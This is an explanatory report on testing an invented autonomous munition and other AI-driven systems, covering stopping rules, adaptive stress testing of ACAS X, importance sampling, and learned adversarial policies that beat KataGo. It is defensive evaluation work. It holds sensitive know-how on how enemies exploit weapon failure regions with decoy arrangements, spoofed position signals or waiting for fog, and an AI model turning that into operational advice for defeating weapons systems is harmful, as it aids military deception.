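### Stopping after covering the reachable conditions

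Testers could instead try everything the enemy can do, to a stated resolution. Suppose the enemy has five identical decoys and a field 100 metres square to place them in. If the testers divide the field into 10-metre squares and put at most one decoy in each, there are about 75 million arrangements. At a million simulated missions a day, testing each arrangement once would take about 75 days.

The result covers only the arrangements the testers tried, and if the munition has a machine-learning component, they may have no grounds for extending the result to arrangements in between. Using 5-metre squares would raise the number of arrangements to about 83 billion and the testing time to 228 years. The testers have also fixed the number of decoys, their temperature and the direction of the munition's approach, and an enemy could vary at least the first two.

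Software testers often measure coverage by how much of the code their tests have run. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, point out that nobody can decide in general whether a given piece of code is reachable, so testers who have covered 80% of a program may have covered everything reachable or much less. Testers can instead stop when progress slows, for example when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes, an example given by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*. This is a sensible way to save computer time, but it shows only that the testers' own search is finding little that is new. Even covering all the code would not rule out a failure that an adversary could cause, because a target-recognition system uses the same code to process harmless arrangements of decoys and the one that fools it.

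### Stopping after a proof

A mathematical proof can cover every scenario in a set, including untested ones. Under the likelihood aim, even a partial proof greatly reduces the testing needed. If it covers everything except a part with probability w, the testers need only draw runs from that part. Ray and Thakkar show that supporting a claimed failure rate of τ then takes 3w/τ runs without a failure. For a claimed rate of one in a billion, a proof that covers all but a thousandth of use cuts the number of runs from three billion to three million. If the proof covers all but a millionth, 3,000 runs are enough.

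Against an enemy, the proof has to cover every situation the enemy can cause. The enemy will bring about any unproved situations it can, even if they account for only a millionth of ordinary use.

Proofs on that scale are not feasible for most software. Ray and Thakkar tested their tool on 126 small programs that work with whole numbers, and it established the exact failure rate for 59 of them. They leave inputs chosen by an adversary to future work. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that it will very rarely be possible to make a neural network robust to every possible disturbance of every input. They prefer to estimate the proportion of inputs that fail, since some risk is accepted in every practical application. This argument is good for region A but weak for region B, where an adversary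 needs only one failing arrangement.

Proof is more realistic for a small component, such as the separate check that keeps the warhead from arming outside a fixed area. Engineers might prove that this check works for every output of the target-recognition software, so that no arrangement of decoys could cause a strike outside the area. The proof would still assume that the munition's position reading is correct, so an enemy able to send false position signals could defeat the check. Decoys could also divert the munition to a civilian vehicle inside the area.

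### A rule for an enemy with limited influence

There is an intermediate case between random conditions and an enemy who can choose any scenario. Suppose the enemy can make some scenarios more common, but none of them more than k times as common as in the profile. The failure probability it can cause is the sum of the new probabilities over all the failing scenarios. Each is at most k times the old one, so the sum is at most k times the old sum:

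failure probability under the enemy ≤ k × p.

After n clean runs from the profile, p is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so the bound becomes

3k/n.

To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 missions, testers therefore need 3,000 × k clean runs.

| How much the enemy can multiply a scenario's probability (k) | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 million |
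| 600,000 | 1.8 billion |

The rule works best when the enemy has only rough control. If 5% of target vehicles normally stand under trees, an enemy that hides them all there makes those scenarios 20 times as common, assuming it does not also choose each vehicle's exact position. Testers who expected this move could do better by making 3,000 separate runs with every vehicle under trees. The rule is more useful when testers can limit the enemy's influence but cannot predict how the enemy will use it.

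The last row is for region B, whose inducement rate in the example is 0.06. Dividing that rate by B's failure rate of 1 in 10 million gives a k of about 600,000. The 1.8 billion runs would take almost five years at a million a day.

Thirty million runs would have a 95% chance of finding B. The requirement is 60 times higher because testing must also rule out regions 60 times rarer than B, which the same enemy could turn into a failure on 1 mission in 1,000.

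The rule's weak point is k, which testers can calculate for region B only because the example gives them B's failure rate and the enemy's behaviour. For regions they have not found, they would have to set an upper limit on k based on what the enemy controls. If the enemy can place every decoy exactly where it likes, it can multiply the probability of one particular arrangement almost without limit, and the rule then gives no usable number.

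### What testers can defend in a report

Each stopping rule supports a different claim, and each claim needs its assumptions beside it. For the munition, the claims might look like this:

| Stopping rule | Claim the testers can defend | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean runs from the profile | With 95% confidence, the munition fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions under the attached profile | B and C almost certainly remain if they were there at the start |
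| 830 clean runs with a prior belief | The same rate, given 90% prior confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000, for the attached reasons | The prior confidence may be too high, and 830 runs miss A 44% of the time |
| Red team with 60 times the enemy's effort | The team found nothing, so an equally skilled enemy with the stated access and time has at most a 5% chance | The enemy may learn faster or work longer, and the team did not look for A or C |
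| Full coverage of a 10-metre grid | The munition passed all 75 million arrangements of five decoys in the stated conditions | It may fail between grid points or with a sixth decoy |
| Proof of the arming check | The warhead cannot arm outside the area if the munition's position is correct | The enemy may falsify the position, or divert the munition inside the area |
| 1.8 billion clean runs from the profile | With 95% confidence, the failure rate stays below 1 in 1,000 if the enemy multiplies no scenario by more than 600,000 | The enemy may have finer control than the testers assumed |

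An army that cares about both kinds of failure needs at least two of these claims, with a separate budget for each. Extra red-team hours cannot make up for missing profile runs, because the red team has no reason to fly the munition into ordinary fog. If the money runs out before the testers meet a stopping rule, they can report a weaker claim. For example, 1,000 runs without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and a red team that completed 10 times the enemy's effort instead of 60 times can report an upper limit of 26%.

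## Simulation experiments in searching for failures

An adaptive search can find rare failures in far fewer runs than tests drawn at random from the operational profile. It needs a score for comparing scenarios to choose the next one, and that score largely determines whether it finds failures like those in region A, the mix of dusk and fog, or those in region B, the arrangement of decoys.

### Searching for the most likely failure

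Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, software that detects possible collisions between aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend.

The simulation advances in short steps. At each step the search picks a disturbance, which can be anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's decision to turn. A model gives every disturbance x a probability p(x | s), where s is the current state of the simulation. The score has three parts:

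- At each ordinary step, the search receives log p(x | s), which is close to zero for a likely disturbance and strongly negative for an unlikely one.
- If the run ends in a failure, the search receives a fixed bonus R.
- If the run ends without a failure, the search loses d, the miss distance, which measures how close the system came to failing.

A run that ends in failure after k disturbances therefore scores

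R + log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ = R + log(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ).

The bonus is the same for every failure, so the failure with the most probable sequence of disturbances scores highest. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, since two aircraft that pass 300 feet apart score better than two that pass 3,000 feet apart.

An invented example with three disturbances per run and a bonus of zero shows how the parts combine:

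| Simulated encounter | Probabilities of the disturbances | Sum of logs | Score at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision after one odd turn | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | −3.7 | 0 | −3.7 |
| Near-collision after two very odd turns | 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 | −9.9 | 0 | −9.9 |
| Ordinary flight, passing 300 feet apart | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.1 | −300 | −302.1 |

The ordinary flight is the most probable of the three, but its miss distance gives it the lowest score. If the engineers measured miss distance in thousands of feet, the ordinary flight would score −2.4 and rank above both near-collisions. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large enough gap between the bonus and the penalty for a miss.

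For the invented munition, the logarithms of the failure rates are about −6.9 for region A, −13.8 for the timing fault in region C and −16.1 for region B. If each region were a single scenario, a search that found all three would return A first, then C once engineers had repaired A, and B only after they had repaired C as well. The search could simulate the decoys that fool the munition and still discard them because failure in fog is more likely.

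The search also compares single sequences of events, but a failure region can contain many. It would rank one sequence with a probability of 1 in 10,000 above every sequence in a region of 1,000 with probabilities of 1 in 100,000 each, although that region would cause a failure on 1 mission in 100.

### Results for aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, whose probabilities came from a statistical model of US radar records. The simulated pilots always obeyed the software's instructions, responding five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one.

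The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software as a compiled program, so the search could not read its internal state. The search chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers and could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. It built a tree of these choices, going back most often to branches that had scored well or that it had rarely tried.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random sampling found none when it was given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters. The 18% and 25% are not failure rates, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the search then steered the pilots towards one. The results do not show whether a near-collision was impossible in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters or whether the search missed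 it.

Most of the two-aircraft failures required unusual manoeuvres, such as a sudden dive towards another aircraft just before passing it. One of the three-aircraft failures looks more like a defect with a single fix. The software coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

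A second version of the search ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and looked for encounters in which only one failed. Using 2,700 starting positions to search for each system's failures, it found 28 near-collisions that only ACAS X failed to prevent and 39 that only TCAS failed to prevent. The 28 came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22, so many are probably variants of the same failure. ACAS X also did better in much larger sets of simulated encounters, where it reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

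### Removing the likelihood term

Without the log-probability, both near-collisions in the table would score zero, so the search could return either, and it would often return something far-fetched. Lee and colleagues point out that testers can make almost any system fail if they put no limits on the disturbances, since an oncoming car can always swerve across the road too late for anyone to avoid it.

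*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects figures on driving simulations that put few limits on the behaviour of other vehicles. A manual analysis of 192 crashes from the tool AV-Fuzzer attributed 151 to the other vehicles. With a second tool, DriveFuzz, the other vehicles were at fault in 10 of 31 crashes. In a third experiment, cars with random starting positions and constant speeds caused all 1,109 crashes. The tools differ from adaptive stress testing in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the likelihood term.

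The maker of a driverless car can reasonably set most of those crashes aside, but an army testing a weapon cannot, because an enemy driver may swerve on purpose. The army's testers could replace only the log-probability in the score with the cost to the enemy, and exclude any disturbance the enemy cannot cause. The search would then leave out fog, and a cheap arrangement of decoys would score well however rarely it occurred by chance.

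Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a score that falls between these two. They trained a program to steer two ships into the path of a third, which carried collision-avoidance software. The program could give each attacking ship up to five new waypoints, with a turn of at most 30 degrees at each. Instead of using a measured probability, the score penalised abrupt changes in steering according to a bell curve centred on no change. It also rewarded courses that would intercept the third ship.

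Sitorus and colleagues assumed the curve and did not fit it to records of real traffic. A good score therefore means that a ship steered smoothly, not that it steered as real captains usually do. The attacking ships behave rather like a hostile vessel trying to look ordinary.

The best version of the program, which had a memory of earlier observations, caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic cases on which it had trained. Two versions without a memory caused collisions in 58 and 54. The software under test had a known weakness. It could react to only one ship at a time, and always did so by going to half throttle and turning to starboard. The experiment is good evidence that a search can exploit a weakness of this kind, but weaker evidence that it would discover one nobody suspected.

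### Searching for changes in behaviour

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool searches for boundaries at which an underwater vehicle's behaviour changes. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives an example in which slightly moving one obstacle closes a narrow channel. On one side of this boundary the vehicle collides, while on the other it avoids the collision, calculates that it lacks the fuel for the longer route, and heads for its recovery point.

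The most effective version of the tool chooses scenarios that are far from earlier tests and for which it predicts varied results. Neither measure accounts for how often a scenario would occur in use. Unless the testers exclude waters the vehicle rarely enters, the tool will run as many tests at a boundary there as at one along the vehicle's daily route.

The tool also does not separate conditions that an enemy controls from those the enemy does not. It can vary obstacles, no-go areas, ocean currents and start times. An enemy could place some of the obstacles but could not change the currents. The only adversary is the algorithm that picks difficult conditions, and Lee and colleagues also describe their search as an adversary.

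Early versions of the tool assumed that a scenario always produces the same result. Mullins and colleagues dropped this assumption by adding errors to the vehicle's estimate of its own position, then ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on the first run, failed its mission on the second and broke a safety rule on the third. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle can handle a scenario reliably. Even if a scenario leads to failure half the time, five runs will all succeed about 3% of the time.

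With large position errors, the tool classified the whole test space as a boundary, because almost any scenario could either pass or fail. Mullins and colleagues avoided this by replacing pass or fail with measured distances, such as how close the vehicle came to its waypoint. Those distances still changed sharply when the vehicle chose a different route, but much less when it drifted slightly off course.

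### Turning search results into a failure rate

Testers can turn the results of a search into a failure rate in use with importance sampling, which weights each run by the scenario's probability under the profile divided by its probability under the search. The saving in runs can be enormous. Suppose the search lands in a region on a fraction s of its runs and the munition always fails there. After n runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate, is

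√((1/s − 1) / n).

Drawing from the profile is the case where s equals the failure rate. If the search lands in the region on one run in ten, the testers need these numbers of runs for a standard error of 10%:

| Region | Runs drawn from the profile | Runs chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|
| A: dusk and fog | 100,000 | 900 |
| C: timing fault | 100 million | 900 |
| B: decoy arrangement | 1 billion | 900 |

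These figures assume that the failure region is already known, and finding it may take far more runs. For region B, the 900 runs would confirm a rate of 1 in 10 million for an enemy that places its decoys blindly, but they would not measure the risk from an enemy that places them to cause a failure.

Testers can reweight the same runs to get a more useful estimate, one that accounts for an enemy trying to cause failures. If they assume an enemy that creates the conditions in region B on 6% of missions, each failed run there gets a weight of 0.06 / 0.1, or 0.6, and the estimate rises to about 6%. They can repeat this for several assumed enemies without running another simulation.

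Failure regions that the search rarely visits are a more serious problem. If the munition has a second failure region as common as A, and the search visits it once in a million runs, the 900 runs will almost certainly miss it. The testers will then report a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, with a standard error of 10%, when the true rate is 2 in 1,000. As a precaution, they can draw half of the runs from the profile, so that no scenario has a weight above 2. If those 450 runs reveal nothing new, the zero-failure bound still allows an undiscovered failure rate of up to about 1 in 150.

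Li and colleagues describe subset simulation, which also reduces the number of runs needed, by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million failure might be the last of six stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before. If runs in different stages were independent, 1,000 runs per stage would give about the same precision as 18 million runs drawn from the profile.

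Adaptive stress testing does not produce an estimate of this kind, because it keeps only the best failures it finds. Lee and colleagues give each near-collision a probability density, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testers can use these densities to compare encounters, but a density is not the chance that an encounter will happen.

### Looking for different failures

A search that has found one failure can easily use its remaining simulation runs to find near-copies of it. In one set of 330 driving scenarios that Li and colleagues discuss, 52 ended in crashes, but the crashes involved only four distinct situations. One repair might prevent dozens of them, so the testers had learned much less than the count of 52 suggests.

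*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* describes a search that tries to avoid this. It combines many cheap tests, usually simulations, with a few expensive tests of the real system or a closer copy. It uses both sets of results to predict how badly the system would do in each untried scenario. It then shortlists scenarios unlike those already tested, keeps those where the predicted performance is bad enough, and divides them into groups so that each batch of expensive tests includes one from every group.

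The method searches for failures that are both likely and varied. "Likely" refers to how probable it is that the system will fail if testers try the scenario, not how often the scenario will occur in use. A decoy arrangement and a foggy evening would rank equally if the munition were equally likely to fail in both.

Across the study's tasks, the search found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and competing searches. In one task, a four-legged robot had to move at a commanded speed. The search used 2,000 simulated runs to choose its trials, and about 60% of those trials revealed failures, compared with 50% for the strongest competitor. About 20% of the search's trials revealed severe failures, while the competitor found none. These results come from only two repetitions of 30 trials each, so the gap between 60% and 50% could be due to chance.

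Finding many failures and finding varied ones are partly conflicting aims. The study shows this with software that detects vehicles in road images, by removing parts of the method:

| Version of the search | Share of tests that revealed a failure | Spread of the failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only for unfamiliar scenarios | 11% | 0.91 |
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Looks only for predicted failures | 32% | 0.48 |

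Spread is the average distance between failures in the space of scenarios. The version of the search that found the most failures had the smallest spread, so testers who judged a search by how many failures it found would choose the one most likely to keep returning to the same few regions.

### Why hard tests cannot replace easy ones

Worst-case testing assumes that if a system handles the hardest version of a situation, it should also handle the easier ones. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on eight openly available autopilots for cars.

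In Li and colleagues' tests, the autopilot had to cross or join the path of an approaching car that had the right of way, while a third car stood still on the road beyond. They call one test harder than another if every safe way of driving through the first would also be safe in the second. Increasing the gap to either car can therefore only make a test easier.

The hardest test that is still fair has gaps just large enough to get through. If the autopilot's car needs 2 seconds to reach the junction and the other car approaches at 15 metres per second, the approaching car must start at least 30 metres away. If the autopilot's car needs 10 metres to stop from its speed at the junction, the stationary car must be at least 10 metres beyond the junction. A consistent autopilot that gets through with gaps of 30 and 10 metres should also get through with 40 and 20.

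Five of the eight autopilots passed a harder test and then had an accident or broke a safety rule in an easier one:

| Autopilot | Situation | Share of tests with this kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | Merging, lane change | 1.7%, 3.8% |
| MILE | Junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Merging | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | Merging | 4.9% |

Apollo has separate modules for tasks such as planning, while the other four use AI to go directly from sensor data to driving decisions. The three remaining autopilots did not fail in this way, but one of them, LGSVL, failed at traffic lights from all four starting states that Li and colleagues tried.

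Small changes that should have made no difference sometimes changed how the driving systems behaved. LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres away, but when Li and colleagues added a second car behind that one, LMDrive stopped and waited for both to pass. The Carla autopilot got through one difficult junction by accelerating. When they started a new test partway through the manoeuvre, with the same positions and speeds, the autopilot accelerated more gently and crashed.

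Only one of the eight autopilots braked consistently, and none accelerated consistently. Apollo, for example, needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when a test began at that speed than when it had slowed to that speed from 30.

The percentages depend on which gaps Li and colleagues chose to test, so they are not accident rates, and these autopilots are not weapons. Still, five counterexamples in eight systems show that testers cannot take the assumption for granted. A munition that passes against the most elaborate decoys its testers can devise may still fail on an ordinary foggy evening. An enemy might also defeat it with two decoys after it has passed a test with five. Unless testers have separate evidence that the system behaves consistently, they need to run it under common conditions as well as in the worst cases.

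### Failures that the simulator leaves out

The simulated aircraft in the experiments by Lee and colleagues had noiseless sensors, so a near-collision that required a false radar reading could not occur in any run. Disturbances to which the model assigns zero probability cannot occur either. Searching longer does not help in either case, and importance sampling has no runs with these events to reweight.

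Testers can correct a wrong probability in a simulator more easily than they can make up for a missing condition. The same simulator left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues concluded that sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft must be even rarer than their model predicted. Testers can then give less weight to runs that contain such manoeuvres.

A simulator might represent a decoy as a box that gives off the right amount of heat. If the munition's real mistake depends on how wet metal reflects the evening sky, region B does not exist in that simulator. The testers could run all 75 million arrangements of five decoys on their 10-metre grid without finding a failure, and the munition would still dive at the wrong object in the field.

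Comparing simulator results with results from more realistic tests can reveal some of these gaps. In the vehicle-detection task in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, results on computer-generated images had a correlation of about 0.5 with predicted results on real images, and using them helped the search considerably. In a driving task, the correlation was only about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred, and the simulator results added little. A low correlation is a reason to distrust the simulator in the conditions testers have tried both ways, but the comparison doesn't cover kinds of decoy that nobody has modelled or brought to the range.

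## Experiments with opponents who adapt to the system

The clearest evidence that an opponent can learn to trick a system by studying it comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The best Go programs play far better than any human and learn by playing against themselves, which might seem to make them unusually hard to trick.

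### An attacker trained against one Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could submit any board position to KataGo's neural network and receive the output, but could not read the values inside the network. When it looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as the attacker started to win.

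The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was undecided, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

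The researchers repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This second attacker took 14% of KataGo's training computing, or about three weeks on 100 graphics processors of the type Wang and colleagues used. That is more than 100 times the cost of the first attack, but the second one also works when KataGo looks ahead. Against KataGo without the passing rule, it achieved these results:

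| Look-ahead steps per KataGo move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 steps of look-ahead. More look-ahead helps, but it is not a practical fix because ten million steps take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware.

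The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It wins only by steering KataGo into positions that ordinary games hardly ever reach. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting either weakness. This suggests that testers drawing from ordinary games would have needed an enormous number of them to notice the ring, although it is not a measured failure rate.

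People can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, another very strong program, although the automated attacker had won only 6.1% of its games against it without further training. Finding the weakness took a lot of computing and a copy of KataGo, but he could exploit it without either. Similarly, an enemy that can't find a weapon's failure region might still learn of it from an ally that can.

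### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version that used only 32 look-ahead steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, for about half as long as before, and it won 47% of games against a version using 4,096 steps, still capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

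Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough repairs. The first was KataGo's own programme of training on attack positions, which had continued to grow. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network had caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program:

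| Repaired program | What the new attacker exploits | Look-ahead steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A needless gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

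The gift attack was new and did not involve rings. Training it took 6% of the computing used to train the program it beat. KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training in February 2024, but the May version still lost most of its games to another ring attacker.

Whether these repairs fixed one failure region and left others depends on whether the rings count as one region or many. A human sees a single mistake, and Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can easily learn to avoid it. But no single fix they tried removed all the rings, so for this kind of training the ring weakness is many failure regions. An opponent can move from one to the next, as the enemy in the munition example switches to a second arrangement of decoys.

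The repairs did increase the computing needed for a successful attack. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against this final version. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 look-ahead steps, but only 4% at 4,096 steps, where it stopped improving. A red team that had tried only this attacker might have declared KataGo safe at 4,096 steps. Yet the attacker from the ninth round, trained with about a quarter of the computing used to train the repaired KataGo, won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. A failed attack is evidence about that attacker's method and the computing it used, and another team may succeed from a different starting point.

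Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest developing ways to find varied attacks with less computing, so that a program can train against many more of them. They suspect that self-play is the underlying cause of the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly, just as testers who draw cases only from a profile may never reach region B.

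A later design combines the two types of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested it against the ring attack, and Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable. They refer to a test on existing ring positions, which is easier to withstand than an attacker trained against the new design.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit, but similar tests have found weaknesses in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers froze several trained players of a two-player game and trained a new opponent against each one. Each new opponent eventually won more than half its games. Players that had trained against opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one that had trained alone.

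*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player game, opponents trained to beat an early version of Solly gained about 1 unit per round. Against versions trained with much more self-play, they gained about 0.25. Self-play removed much of the weakness in this game, at least against that type of opponent.

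### Drones and aircraft facing learned opponents

Researchers have begun similar experiments with drones, in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. Most of these experiments still use evaders that follow fixed rules, according to *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A pursuer that does well against such an evader can still be easy to defeat.

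In the simulations of *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an evader trained through competition made sharp manoeuvres, and pursuers following fixed rules often crashed while chasing it. A pursuer trained against this evader crashed much less and caught it more often than any of the other pursuers. But it performed significantly worse against simpler evaders, especially one that hovered in place. It had learned to anticipate violent manoeuvres but not to take advantage of a stationary target.

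Li and colleagues found autopilots that passed a hard test but failed an easier one, and training against a difficult opponent seems to have produced the same pattern here. Testers who use only the cleverest opponent they can build could therefore miss failures in easier situations. If an army improved its munition only against ingenious enemies, the munition might get worse at simple tasks such as finding a parked truck.

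In *AgilePE* (2026), a simulated evader learned to dash and then turn to the side, exploiting the pursuer's fixed rule of flying straight at it. More training against a learned opponent did not reliably improve a self-trained pursuer's results against a scripted target. Its score fluctuated between 0.28 and 0.58, with no steady trend.

One remedy is to keep training against old opponents. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) did this with small four-rotor drones, and reports that they retained earlier skills better and coped with a wider range of opponents. The researchers flew the controllers on real drones as well as in simulation. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) applies a similar idea to simulated groups of fighter aircraft, starting with one rule-based expert opponent and adding learned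 ones over time.

A large pool of opponents makes training more varied, but beating the pool does not prove that the system is robust. The repaired KataGo beat the attackers it had trained against and still lost to new ones. A more demanding test is to freeze the finished pilot and give someone time to train a new opponent against it.

### When errors in noise predict an attacker's success

The two aims of testing would conflict less if likely failures and failures an enemy can cause came from the same weaknesses. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that in image classifiers they partly do.

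Their explanation is geometric. A computer can store a small colour picture as 3,072 numbers, so each picture is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Suppose a flat boundary separates the pictures a classifier labels correctly from those it gets wrong. If random noise typically changes each number by 0.1, the noisy picture ends up about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, from the original.

Almost all of that movement runs parallel to the boundary and does no harm. The movement towards the boundary is typically only 0.1. If 1% of noisy pictures still cross it, the boundary must be about 2.3 times that far away, at a distance of 0.23. An attacker can go straight there with a change more than 20 times smaller than the noise. In general, the distance is

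d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the typical noise in each number, μ is the error rate in noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts that rate into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.1, the formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.52 |

Making a classifier's errors in random noise 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance an attacker has to move an input to cause an error. A classifier can therefore rarely make errors in random noise and still be easy to fool on purpose.

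The boundaries of real neural networks are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula works fairly well for most pictures they tried. For one picture, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.08, and their search found one at 0.16. For another, it predicted 0.25, and the search found 0.19. A theorem also guarantees part of the result for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy versions of a picture wrong, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within d of an error.

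A repair aimed at one kind of error can reduce the other. Classifiers trained on attacks made fewer errors in random noise, and classifiers trained on noise became somewhat harder to attack. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) similarly claims that training a flight controller against an opponent that tries to destabilise the aircraft should also help it handle unforeseen disturbances.

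However, training a classifier on attacks does not help in all natural conditions. In the densest fog Ford and colleagues simulated, an ordinary classifier was right 77% of the time, while one trained on attacks was right 44% of the time. At the lowest contrast, the figures were 86% and 55%. If a munition's vision behaved the same way, training it to resist small deceptive changes could enlarge region A, the mix of dusk and fog.

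The link also failed for a handwritten-digit classifier trained on attacks. It resisted small changes well, but its accuracy fell to 27.5% when random specks covered the digits, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary classifier. The geometry may not help much with region B either, because moving five decoys changes a picture a great deal, and the formula does not connect errors in random noise with errors that far from the original scene.

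### Which attackers to assume

Much research on fooling classifiers assumes that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this assumption in more than fifty papers on defences. They could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice.

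A common research example is a stop sign with subtle alterations that fool a driverless car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works in any light. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway because the wind blows some down. Similarly, an army hiding a tank would probably try a camouflage net before a specially designed deceptive paint pattern.

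They therefore ask researchers to state what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and who has to act first. The order matters because a defender who has seen an attack can train against it, as KataGo's developers did. An army that fields a munition usually has to act first, and the enemy can then study the munition.

Defences designed for the wrong attacker can look much better than they are. One handwritten-digit classifier had withstood many attempts to fool it with tiny changes to the image. When Gilmer and colleagues changed the background as much as they liked while leaving the digits readable, the classifier failed every time. Even drawing a line across the image in a random direction fooled it after a median of six attempts.

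They also describe an attacker who changes nothing and waits for the classifier to make an ordinary mistake. Any defence that increases ordinary errors helps this attacker. If the munition circled for hours, for example, vehicles could wait for fog before moving, and the enemy could then exploit the failure in region A.

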